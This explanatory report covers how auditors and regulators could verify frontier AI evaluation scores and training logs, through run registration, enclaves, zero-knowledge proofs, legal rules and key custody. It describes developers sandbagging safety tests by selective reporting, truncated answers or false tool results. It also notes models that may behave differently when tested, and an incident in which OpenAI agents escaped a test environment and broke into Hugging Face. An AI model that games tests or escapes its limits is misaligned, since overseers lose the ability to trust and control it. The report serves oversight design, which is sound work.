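|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 47% | 25% |
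| 5 | 44% | 52% |
| 10 | 42% | 77% |
| 27 | 40% | 98% |

The last row is plausible. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before the model's launch. Only the top scorer's result became public. These were different variants, not repeated runs of one model, but picking the best of them exploits chance in the same way.

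An auditor who repeated the test and got 50% could not prove that the developer had cheated, because two honest runs would differ by eight points or more about 29% of the time. Even if the auditor established that the true rate was 50%, the developer could attribute its lower score to luck, since about one honest run in 15 would score 42% or lower.

Scores vary most between runs when a model has even odds on every question. A model that always passed the same 50 of 100 questions would score 50% every time, and most real models probably fall in between. Chance still matters in practice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, concludes that ranking different set-ups takes tens of runs.

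### Registering every attempt

The developer can rule out this kind of selection by announcing each run before it knows the result:

1. It sends the auditor and a witness an attempt number, with hashes of the weights, test set, prompts, tools, settings and grader.
2. The auditor replies with a random number, which the test software uses as the seed for the model's random choices.
3. The software runs the test and logs the outputs as they appear.
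4. The developer closes the attempt with a score, or with a reason for stopping early.

If the auditor has ten registrations and the developer reports one score, nine results are missing. The auditor can ask for them and average all ten, which would usually give a figure within about three points of 50%.

The auditor's seed matters because registration alone would not prevent secret rehearsals. The developer could run the test privately ten times, register an eleventh attempt and submit the worst set of answers from the rehearsals. Compute accounting would not detect such small runs. If the auditor supplied a fresh seed for the registered attempt, the old answers would not match it. The auditor could check this by re-running a few questions with the same seed, allowing for the small differences that make exact replay difficult.

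A developer could still use rehearsals to find a prompt that makes the model do badly, then register that prompt. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the prompts or by making the developer commit to them before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that used advance commitment. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their full method on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models that companies released later.

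Failed runs need a rule too, or a developer could stop a run that was going badly and blame a crash. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment software refused to start unless the plan exactly matched a saved version. One part of the experiment was attempted five times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would record the result as missing if it failed. It failed, and they recorded the result as missing. For a dangerous capability, the auditor could treat a missing result as a high score, which would remove the incentive to abandon runs.

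Software on the developer's own machines cannot enforce any of this by itself, because the developer can change the software. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) relies partly on its logs being hard to fake. They contain the version of the code that produced them, and faking the order of events would have meant fabricating runs that took hours and millions of tokens. That would be hard for most people, but not for a company with 50,000 accelerators, so the registrations should go to an outsider as they happen.

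### Running the test in a sealed environment

Registration does not prove that the registered model produced the answers, but a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, can provide evidence that it did. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine and by the machine's owner. The hardware can sign an attestation that identifies the software running inside.

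Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests inside enclaves when the developer and auditor do not trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. An enclave loads published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation covering both.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor sends the test program and questions in the same way.
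4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and releases one overall result.
5. It publishes a second attestation in a transparency log, linking the result to the hashes.

The questions stay hidden from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Schnabl and colleagues say the second attestation covers the result, but in their pseudocode it covers only the hashes. A working version would also have to sign the score so that nobody could attach a different one.

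The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (toxic replies to users' messages). The enclaves used ordinary processors with limited memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight. They ran the 16-bit version on a GPU (graphics processor) for comparison.

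| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference (running a trained model), but its table shows that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 2.2 times as much as the same number of processor cores without an enclave.

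Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop in MMLU accuracy mainly to the compression and to differences in how much text the model could take in. The drop matters for safety tests because an attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two are equally capable. A developer could therefore obtain a genuine certificate for a weakened copy of a dangerous model.

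Enclaves do not prevent selective reporting either. Each enclave starts with an empty memory, so it has no record of earlier attempts, and the machine's owner could cut its network connection before it publishes an unwelcome result. But the auditor has to encrypt the questions separately for each enclave, so the auditor can count how many times the developer has requested them.

### Faster enclaves

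GPUs with similar protection have removed most of the performance loss. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight Nvidia B200s, with the protection on and off. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Default software settings could raise the loss to 30–40%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar results for Nvidia's protected GPUs, with a performance loss below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

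According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an outsider can verify that a remote GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip with its protection switched on. The processor separately attests to the software it loaded. For an evaluation, that software would also have to hash the model and the questions, as in *Attestable Audits*.

These results cover only speed, because Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, took the protection as given and did not try to break it. As with an HSM, anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the manufacturer. Song (2026) says in *FlashProve-Next* that this approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

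### Proving the score mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor would not have to trust a chip vendor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply one to a test score. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights and proves, for each question, that a model whose weights match that hash gave the recorded answer. A final proof can confirm the overall score without revealing the individual answers.

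To make such a proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations. The proof convinces a checker that the developer knows numbers that satisfy every equation, without listing them. Making the proof takes a lot of computation because the model's calculation is large, and South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small models.

Proofs have since become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If each of the 100 questions used 4,096 tokens, proving the whole test would cost $6.40 and take about two and a half hours.

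Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that they would leak after about 19,000 proofs, or 190 runs of the example test, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, hides the weights and can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time the model takes to process the same text.

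According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check how the model chose among likely tokens, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. A developer could therefore lower the score on a dangerous-capability test by removing the end of each answer. A Sable proof covers every token and the rule for when to stop.

Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that are hard to reproduce exactly. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. The proven score therefore belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the developer also serves them the whole-number version.

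Song's design keeps the ordinary software and checks a random sample of the calculation. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The design is meant to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model, and they would gain little from small changes. A developer that wanted to fail a test might need to change only a few tokens, so an auditor would have to demand much stricter settings.

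Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that, in tests of AI agents, existing proofs cover the model's calculation but not the tools it uses. A developer could make an agent fail by feeding it false tool results, and each step of the model's reasoning would still have a valid proof.

### What a genuine score leaves open

A genuine score can come from a poor test. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming problems from the website Codeforces only if the site had added them before 5 September 2021. The model had probably seen the older problems in training. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes this case and cites a study which found that only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the results.

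The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The recorded weights, prompts and outputs would all be correct, but the model could still show a dangerous ability with real users that it did not show in the test. An enclave cannot prevent this, since it guarantees only that the model ran without interference. Auditors would need other evidence, such as tests that closely resemble ordinary use or analysis of the model's internals.

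A test record also doesn't show which model customers receive. The auditor can at least compare the tested model's hash with that of the last saved copy in the training log. South and colleagues propose letting users challenge the developer, after release, to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. Schnabl and colleagues propose serving the model from an enclave that checks the model's hash and attests to each answer.

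Both methods depend on the developer's cooperation. Even harmless fine-tuning changes the model's hash, so the developer would have to repeat the evaluation or explain why the old result still applied. The hash also does not cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model, which can change its behavior without changing its weights.

### What else auditors need

A good log does not replace access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, what they could see and how many examples they had.

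In one task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. They did better when they could also see the model's raw score and internal layers. A log of final answers also gives auditors too little information to detect such a swap.

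One remedy is to log some of the model's internal values as well. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all of a model's internal values in a Merkle tree and later reveals a sample for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. Checking a sample gives weaker evidence than a full proof, but the method is fast enough to use on every question.

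Access to a model's internals also helped the simulated auditors detect lies by language models. They scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. A lie detector's result therefore does not prove that a model was honest during a test.

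Goyal and colleagues say their method could also study logs, but they did not test this. They also describe an investigation in which outside researchers had limited access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, but they could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A tamper-evident log could have helped them check whether anyone had edited the records they saw, but it would not have let them go beyond the agreed questions.

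## What do current laws and audit arrangements require, and who would hold the keys?

The main American and European rules for frontier AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and keep certain documents. None of them requires a developer to keep a tamper-evident log of its training runs or specifies a cryptographic method for protecting one. An auditor who wants daily checkpoints, signatures or MAC tags has to negotiate for them.

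| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Records to keep | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | None specified | An external auditor or evaluator |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Redacted information, for five years | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Redacted information, for five years | No compulsory audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in Congress | Audit reports and supporting materials, for at least five years | Annual auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
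| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Technical documentation, for ten years under the code | The European Commission, and experts it appoints |

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements) signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

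The companies later agreed that each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

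Auditors are among the accord's sharpest critics. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that it does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, and argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

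Both criticisms come from people with commercial interests at stake. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that provides accredited AI audits, and strict entry requirements would keep out some of its cheaper competitors. But the gap is real, and critics outside the audit business have noticed it too. Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) argues that the accord lets developers decide the scope of their own oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

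An auditor hired in late December 2026 could still write good log requirements into its contract. But checkpoints protect only what the developer logs after the checkpoints begin, so the auditor could not use them to vouch for models the developer trained earlier that year.

### What New York kept and dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

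The amended law dropped that duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. Under the New York State Senate's new text, a developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the redacted information for five years, but need not keep the logs on which the document was based.

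California has the same five-year rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states have identical requirements for transparency reports and published safety plans. The plans must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither state requires the developer to hire an auditor.

Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither requires a developer to keep the records that would show how it counted them. The example developer could delete its 90 daily records in April without breaching either law's retention rule. Deleting them to obstruct an investigation could still be illegal, and courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

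A log could still serve as evidence in a case under these laws. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a developer ran a dangerous-capability test ten times and published only the lowest score, records of the other nine runs could show that it knew of higher scores. New York's new oversight office can also require extra reports by regulation, and might be able to require checkpoints that way.

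### Unredacted records under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give outsiders much more access. A developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual independent audit. The auditor could see all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

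The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. Both the verifier and the developer would have to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. If both copies included the underlying logs and one side changed its copy, the two would no longer match, but the mismatch alone would not show which copy was genuine.

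The bill does not require hash chains, checkpoints or authenticated logs. But it directs the department to set minimum requirements for assessments and a secure method for submitting reports, so officials could add log requirements without going back to Congress. Licence applicants would also have to submit a plan of their methods, which could include checkpoints.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. With the six-month reports, for example, a verifier who arrived in July would see January's logs only as they stood in July.

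The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Trade secrets

AI companies' trade-secret objection to re-running their training also applies to raw logs, because a rival could learn a lot from a developer's data mixture, training settings and failed experiments. All of these laws make allowances for trade secrets. California and New York permit redactions, and the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict annual auditors' note-taking, copying and removal of materials, and require them to work on its premises.

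Those restrictions could make an ordinary audit trail ineffective. An auditor who read the day 41 record in February but could not copy it would have only a memory to compare with the September version. A checkpoint avoids this problem because it is a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about a properly hidden record, so the auditor could take it away if the developer's security rules allowed it.

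Verify-only keys do not resolve the objection, because a MAC does not hide the record and the auditor must still read it to use the tag.

The bill gives licensed verifiers more favorable terms than annual auditors. Security rules for a verifier would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. If an official thought a published assessment was too heavily redacted, the department would review the redactions within 30 days and could examine the full report privately.

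### The EU's documentation rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, including the computing power and time used in training, and test results. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

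Developers that use more than 10^25 operations in training have further duties. The example developer would pass that threshold on 6 January, the sixth day of its run. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it.

The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories agree to keep their model documentation for at least ten years after release, and to control its integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording fits accidental damage or careless edits better than a developer deliberately changing its own figures. The code lets developers choose how to protect the documentation.

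The Act mentions using cryptography to prove where something came from, but in a passage about labelling AI-generated content. It also requires automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Those logs record how a finished system operates, and the requirement does not cover training runs.

### How would an American court treat a tag?

American courts decide whether a record is authentic enough to consider, and then how much weight it deserves. They rarely have to decide whether it provides non-repudiation.

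The first test is easy to pass because Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what a party claims it is. One accepted method is to describe the system that produced a result and show that the system is accurate. For this, a regulator could use the ceremony minutes, the configuration of the auditor's hardware security module (HSM) and a successful verification result from that module. State courts have their own rules, and California's test is similar.

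A tag made with an ordinary shared key might also pass this test, so the dispute would be over how much weight each kind of tag deserves as evidence. A verify-only tag should carry more weight, because the developer would have to explain how the HSM had failed.

Hearsay rules, which limit the use of statements made outside court, should not stop the regulator from using the log, because a party's own statement can be used against it. They are a bigger obstacle for a developer that wants to rely on its own log. The developer would usually have to show that it made the records as part of its regular business, at or near the time of the events they describe, and the judge could still exclude them if they looked untrustworthy. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to send out checkpoints.

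Another federal rule, in force since 2017, makes it easier to prove that a digital copy matches the original. A qualified person can compare the two, usually by their hashes, and certify the match in writing. That person does not have to testify unless the other side raises a real objection. The certification does not show who wrote the original.

Banks have a stronger rule under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for business payments. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes counts as the customer's even if the customer never authorised it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster was not someone it had trusted with payments and did not get in through its own systems.

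This rule comes close to non-repudiation by law, and it does not depend on verify-only keys, since a bank can benefit from it even while holding a key that creates tags. No equivalent rule exists for AI logs. A developer and auditor could write one into their contract, but a regulator outside the contract might be unable to rely on it. The regulator would need its own agreement or a regulation.

### Why would a European seal be stronger?

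The EU's regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, defines an electronic seal as data attached to other data to ensure the latter's origin and integrity. A seal does for a company roughly what a signature does for a person. If the seal is "qualified", which requires an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider, a court presumes that the data is intact and came from the company named.

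Under the presumption, a developer that had put a qualified seal on its day 41 checkpoint would have to produce evidence that somebody else made the seal. Without the presumption, the regulator would have to persuade the court that only the developer could have made it.

The same regulation attaches presumptions to other qualified services, which could cover different parts of a log:

| Qualified service | What a court presumes |
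|---|---|
| Electronic seal | The data is intact and its stated origin is correct |
| Time stamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data is intact |
| Electronic archive | The data stayed intact, and its origin is correct, while in the archive |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are intact and in the correct order |

A MAC tag probably counts as an ordinary electronic seal. A European court could not refuse to consider it just because it is electronic or is not a qualified seal, but the court would not presume anything in its favour.

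A MAC tag probably could not qualify as an advanced or qualified seal. An advanced seal must be uniquely linked to its creator, but the auditor's HSM contains the same secret as the developer's. A qualified certificate must also include the data needed to check the seal, which for a MAC would be the secret key.

### Who should create and hold the keys?

If the parties do use a MAC, who creates the key matters as much as who receives copies. The table assumes every verify-only copy is in an HSM. Under any of these arrangements, the developer can write false records or blame a thief who got into its own systems.

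| Arrangement | Who else could forge the developer's records | The developer's best excuse | Who could lose the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer creates the key and gives the auditor a verify-only copy | The auditor, by defeating its HSM | The auditor defeated its HSM | The auditor |
| The auditor creates the key | The auditor, by keeping an unrestricted copy | The auditor kept a copy | The auditor |
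| A regulator creates the key | The regulator, by keeping an unrestricted copy | The regulator kept a copy | The auditor or the regulator |
| Witnessed ceremony, separate HSMs and a neutral spare | Anyone who defeats an HSM | Somebody defeated an HSM | The auditor and the spare's keeper, together |
| One key held by a cloud company | The company, or whoever controls the account | The company or an administrator made the tag | The same people, by deleting the key |
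| Signatures, with no shared key | Nobody without the private key | None beyond theft | Everyone who kept a signed checkpoint, together |

A regulator has the advantage of being permanent and independent of the developer. But it may also bring the case, so it is the party that most needs to show it could not have forged the evidence. A regulator that created keys for every developer would also hold secrets that could put all their records in doubt at once.

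If the developer creates the key alone, nobody can suspect the auditor of keeping a copy. But the developer could secretly give a copy to someone else and reveal this years later to cast doubt on its own tags. A witnessed key ceremony makes it harder for the auditor to keep a copy or for the developer to share one, and is the best arrangement for a MAC.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, would have a conflict of interest if they held the keys. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google also develops its own frontier models. A cloud company might benefit if a rival's training run appeared to exceed a legal threshold, or if an embarrassing record from a developer it had invested in became impossible to check. The second could happen without fraud, because deleting the key is enough. AWS waits between 7 and 30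 days before it deletes a key that a customer has marked for deletion, but after that nobody can check the tags. The developer and auditor should choose a provider with no stake in any developer, or use two providers with separate keys.

The auditor's incentives may matter more. Under the accord and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has little reason to forge a record that would embarrass its client. It has more reason to overlook a late checkpoint, or to accept a replacement for one that shows something awkward. A verify-only key protects the developer from forgery by the auditor, but it doesn't protect the public when the auditor favors the developer. Independent witnesses do, because the developer and auditor could not then replace a checkpoint on their own.

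### Keeping the evidence for five years or more

Suppose the developer releases its model on 1 May 2027 and withdraws it on 1 May 2029. If it redacted its transparency report on the release date, California and New York would require it to keep the redacted information until May 2032. The FRONTIER Act would require it to keep its audit reports until May 2034. Under the EU code, it would have to keep the documentation until May 2037.

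A memory stick could hold the checkpoints, tags and daily records for all that time, but the saved copies of the model are much larger. If the model had a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the weights would take two terabytes, and hourly copies from the 90-day run would take about 4.3 petabytes. The parties could agree to keep every hash but delete most copies once the auditor had re-run its sample.

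HSMs may not last that long. Their batteries fail, manufacturers stop supporting old models, and the US government normally lists a security certificate as active for only five years. An expired certificate does not mean the HSM was insecure in 2027, so the auditor should keep a dated copy of the certificate with the ceremony minutes.

Because only the developer can issue a new copy of the key, the parties should plan the replacement of the auditor's HSM while they are still on good terms:

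1. Before the old HSM retires, it checks the tag on every checkpoint in front of a neutral witness.
2. The developer and the auditor both sign a list of the checkpoints that passed.
3. The witness adds a time stamp and keeps a copy of the list.
4. The parties hold a new ceremony and use a new key for later records.

By signing the list, the developer admits that the old records are its own, and the old HSM hardly matters after that. The developer could sign such a list at the end of every month, so that only a few weeks of records ever depended on the MAC key alone.

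### How would the parties settle a dispute?

The FRONTIER Act has a procedure for arguments about redactions but none for arguments about whether a record is genuine. An audit contract could supply one:

1. The developer has 30 days after each checkpoint to report an error or a stolen key. After that, the checkpoint counts as its own unless it proves otherwise.
2. If it disputes a record later, both sides stop using their HSMs and preserve the access logs.
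3. An independent expert compares the record with the checkpoints that witnesses received at the time.
4. If the record matches, the expert checks the tag or signature on the checkpoint, using the neutral spare if it is a MAC tag.
5. The developer must then identify what went wrong, such as a theft or a flaw in the HSM, and produce evidence of it.
6. The expert gives a written decision by an agreed date.

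The contract should also specify what happens if either party loses evidence. If the developer cannot produce a record that matches its checkpoint, the expert could assume the highest figure consistent with the other evidence. For the training run in the example, that might mean counting all 50,000 accelerators as busy for the whole day. If the auditor loses its HSM, the developer should have to cooperate in a check with the spare HSM, but should not have to accept an unchecked tag.

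The expert might need to see the full record to explain the decision. To protect trade secrets, the contract could let the expert read the record on the developer's premises and publish only the disputed figure. Regulators should receive the full decision, because a developer and an auditor it pays could otherwise settle an embarrassing dispute in private.
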